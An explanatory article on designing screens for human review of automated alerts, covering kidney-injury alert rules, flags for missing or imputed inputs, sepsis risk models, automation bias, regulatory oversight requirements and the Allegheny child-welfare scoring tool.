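# Interface design for human review of automated alerts: data-quality flags, rule and exclusion displays, and colour-coded cues

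## What the reviewer of an automated alert has to decide

An automated alert is a notice that a computer system raises when a case meets set conditions. A hospital system raises one when a blood test suggests failing kidneys, a bank's when a payment looks like fraud, and a benefits agency's when declared income doesn't match tax records. In many of these settings, a person then reviews the case and decides whether the system was right. Interface design for alert review concerns whether the reviewer's screen shows that a value was missing, which rule triggered the alert and which cases that rule does not cover, and how colour and wording mark this information.

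The machine assessment is the system's conclusion about the case, such as "probable kidney injury". The reviewer is the person who decides whether that conclusion stands. A cue is anything on the screen meant to help the reviewer decide, such as a flag or a short explanation.

### How an alert comes about

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* defines a clinical alert as a software-generated message triggered by a rule, an order, a documentation event or a predictive model. The distinction between rules and models matters most to a reviewer, who can check them in very different ways.

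People write the rule for an alert in advance. England's national alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is a well-documented example. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of the muscles, from the blood, so a quick rise suggests injury. Since March 2015 NHS England has required laboratories to compare each new creatinine result with the patient's earlier ones. According to *Maximising Acute Kidney Injury Alerts* (Sawhney, Marks and colleagues, 2015), the alert fires if the new value is at least 1.5 times the median of the results from the past 8 to 365 days, at least 1.5 times the lowest of the past 7 days, or more than 26 micromoles per litre above the lowest of the past 48 hours. If a patient's median over the past year is 80 and today's result is 124, the ratio is 1.55, which anyone with both numbers can check, and the alert fires.

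A trained model has no such written condition. Developers fit a formula to past cases with known outcomes. The formula turns a new case's inputs into a score, and an alert goes out when the score passes a threshold someone has chosen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that scores head scans for the probability of a bleed. A radiologist can look at the scan but can't redo the tool's calculation, and often no single input accounts for the score.

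Someone has to choose the threshold for an alert, and that choice largely determines how many false alerts reviewers will see. Sawhney and colleagues tested the English rule with its mildest grade, stage 1, switched off. The share of patients with only long-standing kidney disease who set off an alert fell from 14.0% to 2.1%, but two-thirds of the patients with acute injury would have had a late alert or none. Hospitals that want early warnings therefore accept many false ones and rely on staff to sort them out.

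The UK Renal Association's *Acute Kidney Injury Warning Algorithm Best Practice Guidance* describes a kidney alert as a two-step process in which detecting the change in creatinine is only the first. Think Kidneys' *Acute Kidney Injury* (2020), a British table of response times for mental health facilities, tells staff to "confirm or refute" the automated result by comparing the current creatinine, in its clinical context, with the baseline.

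Sawhney and colleagues also ran the English rule over old blood results from one Scottish region and compared its alerts with the diagnosis of a nephrologist (a kidney specialist) who had read the case notes. The rule flagged 1,550 patients, of whom 800 had an acute injury, 325 of them a mild one. Another 305 (19.7%) had long-standing disease and no acute injury, so a reviewer would have had to refute those alerts. The specialist could not classify the remaining 445 because they had too few blood tests. The results dated from 2003 and everyone in the study already had raised creatinine, so the shares won't carry over to a present-day ward. Still, an expert with the full notes could not classify a large group of patients, which is a good reason to give reviewers an option besides yes and no.

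### Confirm, correct or refer

A reviewer who confirms accepts the machine assessment. One who corrects changes or rejects it. One who refers passes the case on because it cannot yet be settled, perhaps by ordering a second blood test or asking a specialist. Much the same choices turn up far from medicine: Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, has reviewers of machine-read invoices and bank statements "correct, confirm, or escalate" each reading. (That paper is a theoretical framework, with no data from users.)

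In practice, overriding an alert does not always mean that the reviewer thinks it is wrong. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 firings of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and put it off to the next visit 182 times (14.6%). In 283 of the overrides, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, and in another 188 that they would review the chart. Those 471 cases are closer to referrals than to corrections, because the doctor wanted better evidence before deciding whether the alert was wrong. *Hospital Digital Transformation* likewise warns against reading much into an override, which can reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or bad timing.

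The reviewer's choice is distinct from whether that choice was right. Lonkar separates four results: the reviewer may correct a machine error, accept a machine error, change an output that was right, or escalate a case that stays ambiguous. A fifth, confirming a right output, is the ordinary result. Accepting a wrong output is a wrongful acceptance, and changing a right one is a wrongful correction. Wrongful corrections are easy to forget when people describe human review as a safety net, but Gaube and colleagues stress that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

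### An invented kidney alert

All the figures in this example are invented, chosen only for easy arithmetic. A hospital alert fires when a patient's creatinine reaches 1.5 times the baseline, the patient's usual level. The rule excludes dialysis patients because a machine clears their blood, so their creatinine rises and falls with the sessions. Out of 1,000 alerts, 600 are right and 400 are wrong. Of the wrong ones, 160 come from a missing or outdated baseline, 140 from unrecorded dialysis, and 100 from causes that no flag can show.

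At the start, the reviewers have no cues. They correct 200 of the 400 wrong assessments, reject 30 of the 600 right ones, and refer no cases.

| Machine assessment | Reviewer confirms | Reviewer corrects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 570 | 30 (wrongful corrections) | 600 |
| Wrong | 200 (wrongful acceptances) | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

In this example, review raises the number of correct assessments from 600 to 770 out of 1,000 (570 correctly confirmed and 200 corrected). But reviewers also confirm 200 wrong assessments, so about 26% of the 770 alerts marked as confirmed are wrong. A doctor who later sees "confirmed" cannot tell which ones.

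Reviewers catch 50% of the wrong assessments and wrongly change 5% of the right ones. Both rates are needed to judge their work, because a reviewer who rejected every alert would catch all 400 errors but also discard 600 correct warnings. The two mistakes also have different consequences. Rejecting a correct alert may leave a kidney injury untreated, while accepting a wrong one may lead to needless tests or to stopping a drug the patient needs. How a hospital weighs these harms is a clinical judgement that can't be read from the table.

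### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Some of the 200 wrongful acceptances will be misjudgements by people who looked at all the evidence. Others may come from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the usual definition from Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

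*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The task was close to the radiologists' real work, but the AI was simulated and the experimenters planted the errors, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how often a nurse or doctor would accept a wrong kidney alert. But trained people reviewing such alerts can probably also see the evidence in front of them and still go along with a wrong suggestion.

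The table leaves out errors of omission, because patients who never set off an alert never reach the reviewer. In the Scottish data, the rule gave no alert for 50 of the 525 patients whose acute injury met the specialist's stricter criteria. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of taking the absence of an alert as active reassurance. Reviewers who know that the review screen flags bad data may likewise assume that an unflagged case has been checked.

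Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts after many that did not matter. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes doctors who become desensitised to a constant stream and respond less to important and unimportant warnings alike. In the case of drug alerts, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports override rates that can exceed 90%, and a slide into overriding as a reflex. (Going by the blood pressure alert, some of those overrides were surely sound decisions.)

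Alert fatigue and automation bias can lead to opposite errors. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, describes a nurse who dismisses the third sepsis alert of the night without much thought, after weeks of false ones, and a novice who delays reporting a patient's decline because the system had not flagged anything. On a review screen, fatigue can lead to wrongful corrections and automation bias to wrongful acceptances. A designer who considers only one of these errors could easily make the other more common. A more prominent warning that an assessment is doubtful might prevent some of the 200 wrongful acceptances but add to the 30 wrongful corrections.

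### What the reviewer needs to know

To do better than this, the reviewer in the example needs to know the state of the inputs, the rule trigger and the exclusions. Each is relevant to different errors.

The state of the inputs means whether the values behind the assessment are present, recent and plausible. It matters for the 160 alerts with a bad baseline. The alert depends on a ratio to the baseline, so if the baseline is missing, the alert can fire only because the system used an estimate or default instead, which is called imputation. An outdated baseline can cause a false alert. Suppose the last stored value is 60, from four years ago, and the patient has since settled at about 110 with chronic disease. Today's result of 112 gives a ratio of 1.87 and an alert, though nothing has happened this week. The English rule guards against this by looking back only one year. If a result is abnormal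 and there is no earlier one to compare it with, the laboratory marks it as abnormal with unknown duration and assigns no stage of injury. Bad baselines can also hide injuries. When Sawhney and colleagues let the rule also count a later fall in creatinine as evidence, it found 96.4% of the acute injuries instead of 90.5%. A flag on the baseline, in whatever form, shows the reviewer which number may be unreliable.

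The rule trigger is the condition that caused the alert, together with the values that met it (creatinine 124, baseline 80, ratio 1.55, threshold 1.5). None of the three causes of error in the example lies in the trigger alone, but the reviewer can see from it that the whole finding depends on the baseline, and so that the baseline is the value to check. *The rate of acute kidney injury (AKI) alert detection* describes a hospital system that shows the grounds for the diagnosis in the pop-up so that staff can check whether the warning is accurate.

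Showing the trigger also helps because the rule in force may differ from the published one. In *Consistency of alerts*, Aylward, Casula and colleagues (2024) used their own code to recompute alerts from the results of 29 English laboratories, then compared them with the alerts the laboratories had sent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 26 laboratories scored above 0.8 and the other three scored between 0.17 and 0.23. Faulty data submission may explain some of that gap. But a reviewer at one of those three laboratories who assumed that the national criteria had triggered the alert could well have been checking it against the wrong rule.

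Exclusions are facts about a case that make the rule inapplicable to it, as dialysis does for the 140 dialysis patients. The system let their alerts through because the record contained no dialysis, so it can't flag these patients, and a line reading "no exclusions apply" would be false. A screen can instead show the criterion beside the state of the record, such as "rule does not cover dialysis patients; no dialysis recorded". A reviewer who has met the patient, or who finds a letter from a dialysis clinic, can then supply the missing fact. Laboratories that try to handle this automatically can exclude too many patients. Aylward and colleagues note that many exclude all alerts from kidney units, which removes the dialysis patients and potentially also patients with chronic disease who are not on dialysis and have a higher risk of acute injury.

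The remaining 100 errors are unflagged, meaning that no cue on the screen marks the assessment as doubtful. If two blood tubes are swapped, for example, the creatinine value can still be present, recent and plausible, the rule covers the patient, and the ratio is calculated correctly from its inputs. Cues that mark doubtful assessments can therefore help directly with at most 300 of the 400 errors, and reviewers already catch some of those without help.

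### What official texts ask for

The closest thing to an official request for such a display is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. It recommends that software give health professionals relevant information about the patient and "other knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, so that they can independently review the basis of a recommendation. It also recommends presenting the most decision-relevant information first, to avoid overload. One of its examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease and indicates whether any expected input was missing from the record.

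The guidance covers which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software is exempt if it meets four criteria. Roughly, it must not process medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, it must support a professional's decision without directing it, and it must let the professional review the basis of its recommendations. The advice on missing inputs concerns the last of these, Criterion 4. It is nonbinding and developers may meet the criterion some other way, so it does not create a duty to show missing data. Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, and the guidance does not set out which other requirements then apply to it.

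Many alerts fail Criterion 4 because FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet it. FDA reasons that the professional is unlikely to have enough time for an independent review, and adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The claim about automation bias is plausible, but it is a regulator's judgement, and the guidance cites only a 2004 conference paper for it. FDA's list of devices includes software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of FDA slides, that the agency has dropped time pressure from its reading of Criterion 3 but kept it for Criterion 4.

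The invented kidney alert would probably be a device as well, because FDA treats a specific diagnostic output such as "probable kidney injury" as failing Criterion 3, whether or not the decision is urgent. Think Kidneys allows 24 hours to consider a clinical review of a stage 1 alert in an acutely ill patient and 72 hours in a stable one, so the reviewer may have time to look. FDA's clearest advice on showing bad inputs is for software that is mostly unlike an alarm, but it also describes well what a reviewer of alerts needs.

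European law is broader and less specific about the screen. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives as it stood on 27 July 2026, covers high-risk AI systems. Providers must design them, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, which the article names, and disregard, override or reverse the output. The article doesn't mention missing values, rule triggers or exclusion criteria. A provider could reasonably argue that reviewers need this information to interpret an output correctly, but that argument relies on the article's purpose, and the wording allows other interpretations.

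Article 14 does not apply yet. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A kidney alert could come under the later date. *Design, validation and implementation of an automated e-alert for acute kidney injury* reports that the University Medical Center Utrecht treated its alert as medical device software and validated it under the EU's rules for laboratory diagnostics. It is doubtful that a fixed comparison such as "1.5 times baseline" counts as AI under the Act, but a trained model doing the same job is much more likely to count.

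If a high-risk system was on the market before its starting date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

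## Showing missing, outdated and faulty inputs

In the kidney example, 160 of the 400 wrong alerts come from a missing or outdated baseline. The arithmetic in those alerts is correct, but a ratio of 1.87 looks the same whether the baseline is last month's blood test, a test from four years ago or a programmer's default. A data-quality flag shows that an input is missing, outdated, implausible or filled in by the system. To write a useful flag, a designer has to know how the bad value got into the calculation and how much the assessment depends on it.

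### How faulty inputs reach the assessment

The simplest fault is a value that nobody measured. A patient with no blood test in the past year has no baseline under the English rule, so the software must either stop or fill the gap. The reason for the gap can matter too. *To Measure What Isn't There* (Fernstad, Alsufyani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of patients who miss medical appointments, whose missing data may itself point to a health problem. A gap can also suggest that a patient is fairly well. Lactate often rises in severe infection, and doctors tend to test it in patients who worry them, so a missing result may mean that nobody was worried. Software that filled the gap with the average lactate of tested patients would then make a fairly well patient look sicker.

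A value may also exist but not have reached the system yet. The field is empty either way, but the reviewer needs to know if a blood sample is already in the laboratory, because the result may settle the question within the hour. Late data can also delay the alert. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) reports interviews with clinicians about software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One emergency physician estimated that a department that relied strictly on the tool would usually be three to four hours behind its own doctors.

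Outdated values are harder to spot than missing ones because the field is filled in. The RCGP, the professional body for British family doctors, advises checking whether an apparent kidney injury is actually chronic disease progressing slowly, especially if the previous creatinine result is more than 12 months old. The date can also be wrong. The Renal Association says laboratories should check that their system doesn't enter a default time, such as midnight, when a sample has no recorded time. If a nurse takes blood at 11 p.m. on Monday and the system stores the time as midnight at the start of that day, then at 5 a.m. on Wednesday the software will treat the 30-hour-old sample as 53 hours old and leave it out of the 48-hour comparison.

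Some faulty values, such as a pulse of 800, are easy to catch, but others look ordinary. The Renal Association warns that blood from an arm with a drip can give a falsely low creatinine. If a patient's true level is 90 and the diluted sample reads 55, the next accurate result gives a ratio of 1.64 and triggers a false alert. Conversely, the RCGP notes that a kidney injury in the past year can leave a falsely high baseline, which hides a new injury. If a hospital holds two records for one patient, the earlier results may be in the record that the software never searches.

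Imputation adds another fault, because an estimate looks like a measurement once the software has written it into the field. Zero is a particularly bad default because it is a legitimate value in many fields, and a check for empty fields won't find it. When an analyser fails to produce a creatinine result, some laboratory systems store the failure as 0, and the Renal Association tells laboratories to exclude these entries. If a 0 from the past 48 hours were left in, a normal creatinine of 80 micromoles per litre would look like a rise of 80, three times the rise that the English rule requires for an alert.

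### Zeros in a sepsis trial

Hospital software can produce such zeros without anyone choosing them. In *Development to implementation to evaluation*, Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the PRECISE trial into the electronic health record of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The trial concerns which fluid to give sepsis patients through a drip. An algorithm sorts patients into four groups by temperature, pulse, breathing rate and the two blood pressure readings. Earlier analyses suggested that patients in one group, Group D, survive more often with balanced fluids than with ordinary saline. When a doctor orders saline for a Group D patient in the intervention arm, an alert suggests switching to balanced fluids.

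The algorithm measures how far a patient is from the typical member of each group. It subtracts the average from each of the five vital signs and divides by the standard deviation (the usual spread between patients). It then squares the differences between these results and each group's typical values, adds them up for each group, and puts the patient in the group with the smallest total.

Before the launch, the team ran the algorithm silently on 25 randomly selected cases and checked each result against a separate calculation. The algorithm classified 21 cases correctly. The other four were missing vital signs, but the record system had filled the gaps with 0 and the algorithm had still assigned a group.

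The published formula uses an average temperature of about 99.0 degrees Fahrenheit and a standard deviation of 1.6, so a temperature of 0 lies about 61 standard deviations below the average and outweighs the other four signs. A systolic pressure of 0 is only about 5 standard deviations below average, but it may be worse for the alert. Low blood pressure marks Group D, the group for which the alert fires, so a missing reading would tend to push patients into that group. Morrison and colleagues don't report which signs were missing or which groups the four patients ended up in. A doctor could not have spotted the zeros from the alert text, which states that the patient may benefit from balanced fluids and lists no vital signs.

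The team fixed this by adding a rule for each vital sign to the first screening step, so that the evaluation stops if any of them is missing. In another 25 charts, the algorithm and the separate calculation agreed every time. These samples are small. Four cases in 25 are consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 36%, and a check of 25 charts has about a 7% chance of missing a fault that affects one chart in ten. The system treats text in a number field as missing, but even after the fix it uses impossible numbers in the calculation without flagging them.

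### Four ways to handle a gap

PRECISE withheld the assessment when a record was incomplete. This is sensible in a trial, because a patient who drops out of the screening still gets usual care. It is riskier in an alarm, because a sick patient with an incomplete record triggers no alert and nobody learns that the software never assessed them.

*Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* (Marcilly, Ammenwerth and colleagues, 2018) collects 60 principles, nearly all from nine earlier publications. One is that the system must keep working when data are missing, and another is to tell users when necessary data are missing. Both seem right, but the support for them is thin because each comes from a single publication. Marcilly and colleagues also matched the principles with known design flaws in real systems, and found no flaw that corresponded to the principle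 about working with missing data.

Software can also show that it is withholding an assessment, as the English kidney rule does when a creatinine result is high and there is no earlier result to compare it with. The Renal Association's guidance gives an example of the comment a laboratory should attach: "creatinine high. ?AKI ?CKD, consider early repeat". This gives the doctor the finding, the two likely explanations, acute kidney injury (AKI) and chronic kidney disease (CKD), and the next step.

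The comment covers only results above the normal range, though. If a slight man's creatinine is usually 50 and is 90 today, the true ratio is 1.8. But 90 is normal for most men, so without an earlier result on file he would presumably get no stage and no comment. Laboratories don't report the rule's negative results either, so his doctor couldn't distinguish "no rise" from "nothing to compare with".

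A second option is to compute the assessment anyway and flag the missing input. Suppose a patient's creatinine is 150 micromoles per litre, the baseline is missing and the software assumes 80. The ratio is 1.88 and the alert fires. It is easy to work out how much that result depends on the assumed baseline.

| Baseline (µmol/L) | Ratio to today's 150 | At or above 1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.50 | Yes |
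| 80 (the default) | 1.88 | Yes |
| 100 | 1.50 | Yes, just |
| 115 | 1.30 | No |
| 130 | 1.15 | No |

All five baselines are plausible for an adult. The reviewer needs to know the highest baseline at which the alert still holds, which is today's value divided by the threshold (150 / 1.5 = 100). A flag that reads "baseline missing" leaves the reviewer to work out whether this matters. Adding "80 assumed" helps, but the reviewer knows what to check if the flag reads "Baseline missing, 80 assumed; alert holds only if the true baseline is 100 or lower". A reviewer who then finds a letter from last spring with a creatinine of 115 can correct the alert at once, and has a clear reason to refer the case if no earlier result turns up.

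The same calculation shows when a flag needs little attention. If today's creatinine were 300, baselines from 60 to 130 would give ratios from 5.0 to 2.3, and the alert would fire with any of them. The stage of injury would still depend on the missing baseline, but the alert itself wouldn't be in doubt. A designer worried about alert fatigue could keep the prominent flag for cases where plausible baselines give ratios on both sides of the threshold.

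The third option is to show a range, here "ratio between 1.15 and 2.5". This shows uncertainty that 1.88 alone does not, but it can mislead in two ways. Someone has to decide which baselines are plausible, and if that person had set the upper limit at 95, the whole range would be above 1.5 and the screen would no longer show that the alert might be wrong. A range also doesn't show how likely each value is. Baselines from 60 to 100 make up 57% of the span, but that doesn't mean the alert is 57% likely to be right, since some baselines are much more common than others.

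Finally, the screen can show which measurement would settle whether the alert is right. A blood test taken today can't recover last year's baseline, but an older result may exist at another hospital or in a duplicate record. A repeat test can also help, because the English rule also fires on a rise of more than 26 within 48 hours. A second result of 177 or higher in that time would therefore support the alert without any old baseline. A steady 150 would point towards chronic disease, though it wouldn't exclude an injury that had levelled off. Marcilly and colleagues recommend that clinicians be able to order such tests from the alert, and to open the patient's record from there to correct wrong data. They make the second recommendation because some systems made users type the same information into the alert and then again into the record.

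### Carrying the uncertainty into a risk score

Dividing by a threshold works for a rule with one missing number, but a trained model may have dozens of inputs, most of them missing when a patient arrives. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to deal with this in SepsisLab, a system that predicts sepsis four hours ahead. They trained it on 26 vital signs and laboratory tests from three sets of hospital records, in which 65% to 75% of the values were missing.

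SepsisLab first estimates each missing value as a range of possibilities with a mean and a standard deviation. It then works out how much the risk score would move if the true value differed from the mean. For inputs i and j, with standard deviations σ, correlation ρ, and slopes g (how steeply the score changes with each input), the variance of the score due to missing values is approximately

U ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ²σᵢ² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ gᵢgⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

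The first sum adds up the inputs one by one, and the second allows for inputs that rise and fall together. As an invented example, suppose a patient's risk score is 0.50 and two unrelated tests, lactate and white blood cell count, are missing. The estimate for lactate has a standard deviation of 1, and the score rises by 0.15 for each unit of lactate, so lactate contributes 0.15² × 1² = 0.0225. The white blood cell count has a standard deviation of 4 but a slope of only 0.01, so it contributes 0.0016. The total is 0.0241, which gives a standard deviation of 0.155 and a 95% range of roughly 0.20 to 0.80. Lactate accounts for nearly all of the total, so it is the test to order. Once the result is in, the range shrinks to about 0.08 either side of the new score.

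The formula is exact only if the score changes linearly with its inputs, so Yin and colleagues trained the model to be nearly linear close to the estimates. The displayed range also depends on the estimated standard deviations. If the software underestimates them for an unusual patient, the range will be too narrow and nothing will reveal the error.

The screen shows the clinician the risk over time as a line with a grey band around it, and lists tests in order of how much each would narrow the band. Selecting a test shows the expected narrowing before anyone draws blood. The 2023 prototype used a different measure to decide when to ask for more tests, the entropy of the prediction, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. Entropy is highest at a risk of 50%, even if no values are missing, so the spread caused by missing inputs is a better basis for a data-quality flag.

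Yin and colleagues found that missing values were the main source of uncertainty in the first 15 hours after admission, and that the model was less accurate where it was more uncertain. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a patient who will develop sepsis above one who won't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The computed gains from requesting selected tests are substantial. When SepsisLab could request 8% of the hidden test results, it scored 0.929 on records from Ohio State University's hospital, against 0.811 when the same share was chosen at random. On the two public datasets, the scores were 0.835 against 0.785 and 0.840 against 0.793. The 2023 prototype scored 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 after requesting 9.6% of them, and 0.90 with all of them.

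All these figures come from stored records and assume that staff carry out every suggested test. When the algorithm suggested a test that nobody had run at the time, Yin and colleagues estimated the result from the patient's other values. Part of the gain may therefore depend on how good those estimates were, and real blood test results could be less predictable.

The evidence from clinicians is much weaker. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration* describes sessions of about 30 minutes in which five physicians and a nurse tried the prototype on ten old cases. All six liked the suggested tests. One said the tests would be more useful as a flag than the current sepsis alert, and another warned against giving too much information at once. But the same six had given the interviews that shaped the design, and the researchers had recruited them through colleagues and acquaintances. Nobody measured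 whether they made better decisions. In the 2024 paper, Yin and colleagues describe an evaluation with clinicians as still under way.

### Experiments on displaying missing values

*Visualization of missing data* (Alsufyani, Forshaw and Fernstad, 2024) surveys research on how people read charts with missing data. In one of the first studies, Eaton and colleagues compared line graphs that drew missing values as 0, left a break in the line, or left a break with an icon that gave the reason. People might not notice missing data when a default value replaced it. Even when they did notice, they could still draw general conclusions from the partial data. They preferred the version that gave a reason.

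Andreasson and Riveiro tested how three ways of showing missing values affect decisions: empty space, a fuzzy area, and empty space with an explanation. Participants liked the empty space with an explanation best and were most confident in their decisions when they saw it. This supports flags that give a reason, such as "no result in the past 12 months". However, confidence is a doubtful measure of success, because a reviewer who feels sure and is wrong does more harm than one who hesitates and refers the case.

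Song and Szafir's results are the most awkward for designers of flags. They showed people bar charts and line graphs in which zeros, averages or a straight line between neighbouring points replaced the missing values. Some versions highlighted these imputed values, some toned them down, some added a note, and some removed them. Highlighting made people rate the data quality higher and feel more confident, and so did straight-line estimates. Displays that broke the line made the data seem worse. A designer might highlight an imputed baseline to make the reviewer doubt it, but these results suggest that this could have the opposite effect, perhaps because a neatly marked estimate looks as if someone has dealt with the problem.

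Leaving out a missing value isn't clearly safer than showing a highlighted estimate. Song, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration*, note that removing values in the Song and Szafir experiment also led to wrong answers when people compared figures or looked for trends. Alsufyani and colleagues give no sample sizes for these studies, and the tasks were quite different from reviewing alerts. Someone reading a trend from a graph can use the neighbouring points, while a reviewer with a missing baseline may have no other value to rely on. The effect on perceived quality is a good reason to test a highlighted estimate before using it, but it doesn't show that reviewers would accept more wrong alerts.

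In the 2021 experiment, which came closer to a real decision, Song and colleagues deleted some financial figures at random and asked 18 graduate students to choose a portfolio from 81 anonymous companies. Nine students used a scatterplot that left out companies with missing figures and gave only a count of them. The other nine saw an estimate of each missing figure, averaged from the three most similar companies, with an error bar. These students used the bars to judge whether an estimate fitted the general pattern, mostly kept to their original plan and reported confidence in their choices. Six of the nine students without estimates had trouble finding out which companies or figures were missing, and students in that group often changed their strategy halfway. Mental effort and frustration did not differ significantly between the groups.

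Song and colleagues didn't measure how good the portfolios were, so we don't know whether the steadier strategy was better. The students rarely bought shares, and each group had only nine people. Their comments are still useful. Four wanted to know what the error bar stood for, such as a 95% range, and five wanted details of the missing information only on request. That preference is reasonable, but the sepsis interviews suggest that it is risky. The existing hospital software explained its risk score, but the explanation was buried so deep that five of the six clinicians didn't know it existed. The display should probably show from the start that a value is missing, with the method of estimation a click away.

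Few studies have tested this with AI assessments, even now. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three physicians review 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were following their treatment. Where data were missing, the system noted the gap in the draft instead of filling it with a guess. If a patient had missed essential monitoring, such as daily blood pressure checks, the system marked the case as urgent regardless of other signs. The physicians rated the drafts' handling of missing data at 4.75, on a scale where 5 represented their own manual reports, and reported no significant time savings.

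This pilot shows that software can state gaps in ordinary clinical text without doctors objecting. It didn't test a version without those statements, so it can't show whether they changed anyone's judgement. Fernstad and colleagues also see a need for more realistic evaluations of missing-data displays.

### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

One study covers staff who worked with faulty inputs in real cases, though no flag warned them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a report of child abuse or neglect for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20. Two models use public records to predict each child's chance of removal from the home and chance of another report, and the worker sees the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the case a mandatory screen-in,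 and workers need a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

Some time later the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some inputs, and that the models had calculated scores from these zeros as if they were real values. As a safeguard against missing data, the tool displayed a score only when there was enough information, which was the case for 92.5% of reports. This presumably did not help here, because the tool would have treated the false zeros as information.

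De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with those workers had seen. Most were equal or close. Workers had screened in 66% of all the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but still 57% of those that should not have had the label. The true difference between right and wrong labels is somewhat larger than nine points, because the 66% includes the wrongly labelled cases. Not all of the screen-ins under a wrong label were wrongful acceptances, since workers screened in about 45% of reports overall and a phone call can justify an investigation whatever the score.

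Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were investigated about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right. The results of the investigations mostly supported the workers' decisions. Among investigated families in the same score range, more than half of those with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

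De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this partly to the information the workers had besides the score. The workers had heard the call and could look up the correct history in the county's records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and staff who started later might rely on it more.

The tool displayed only the score, without an explanation or any of the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two opposite guesses about what would have happened if it had shown the inputs. Workers might have noticed the false zeros and discovered the fault. Or they might have trusted the summary, stopped looking at the original records, and missed more of the children whose risk the tool underestimated. The second guess is consistent with Song and Szafir's finding that highlighted estimates make data look better.

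The study can't settle which guess is right, because the county never used a version that displayed the inputs. The study is retrospective, and as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, it would be unethical to deliberately give workers wrong scores about real children in a trial. The records show what workers decided but not why. Some may have realised that a score was wrong, while others may have judged the call on its merits and hardly looked at the score. The corrected score is still only a prediction, and some mismatches arose because facts about a case changed later, for example when investigators identified a different person as the perpetrator.

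The result applies best to other review screens when reviewers can also see the original records and have time to read them. A reviewer who sees only the alert and a summary of its inputs lacks the kind of records that let the Allegheny workers compensate for the false zeros. A flag on a doubtful input should therefore link to the record that input came from.

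## Showing which rule fired and on what evidence

A link to the original record saves time only if the reviewer knows which record to open. This is easy with a fixed rule, because the trigger is a condition and the few values that met it. A trained model has no such condition, so designers often show an explanation of the model's score instead. Researchers have tested these explanations on students, fraud analysts and doctors, with mostly disappointing results.

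### The kidney alert written out

Take the patient whose creatinine is 124 micromoles per litre against a baseline of 80. A complete trigger display for that alert could look like this (the dates and the earlier results are invented):

| Part of the display | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Condition | Creatinine at least 1.5 times the median of the past 8 to 365 days |
| Value that met it | 124, blood taken 3 March 2026 at 07:40, hospital laboratory |
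| Baseline | 80, the median of 71 (hospital ward, 10 March 2025), 80 (family doctor, 2 September 2025) and 88 (family doctor, 14 January 2026) |
| Result | Ratio 1.55, threshold 1.50 |
| Margin | Alert fires at 120 or above; today's value is 4 above that |
| Other conditions | 7-day and 48-hour comparisons not run, no earlier result in either period |
| Record | A link to each of the four results |

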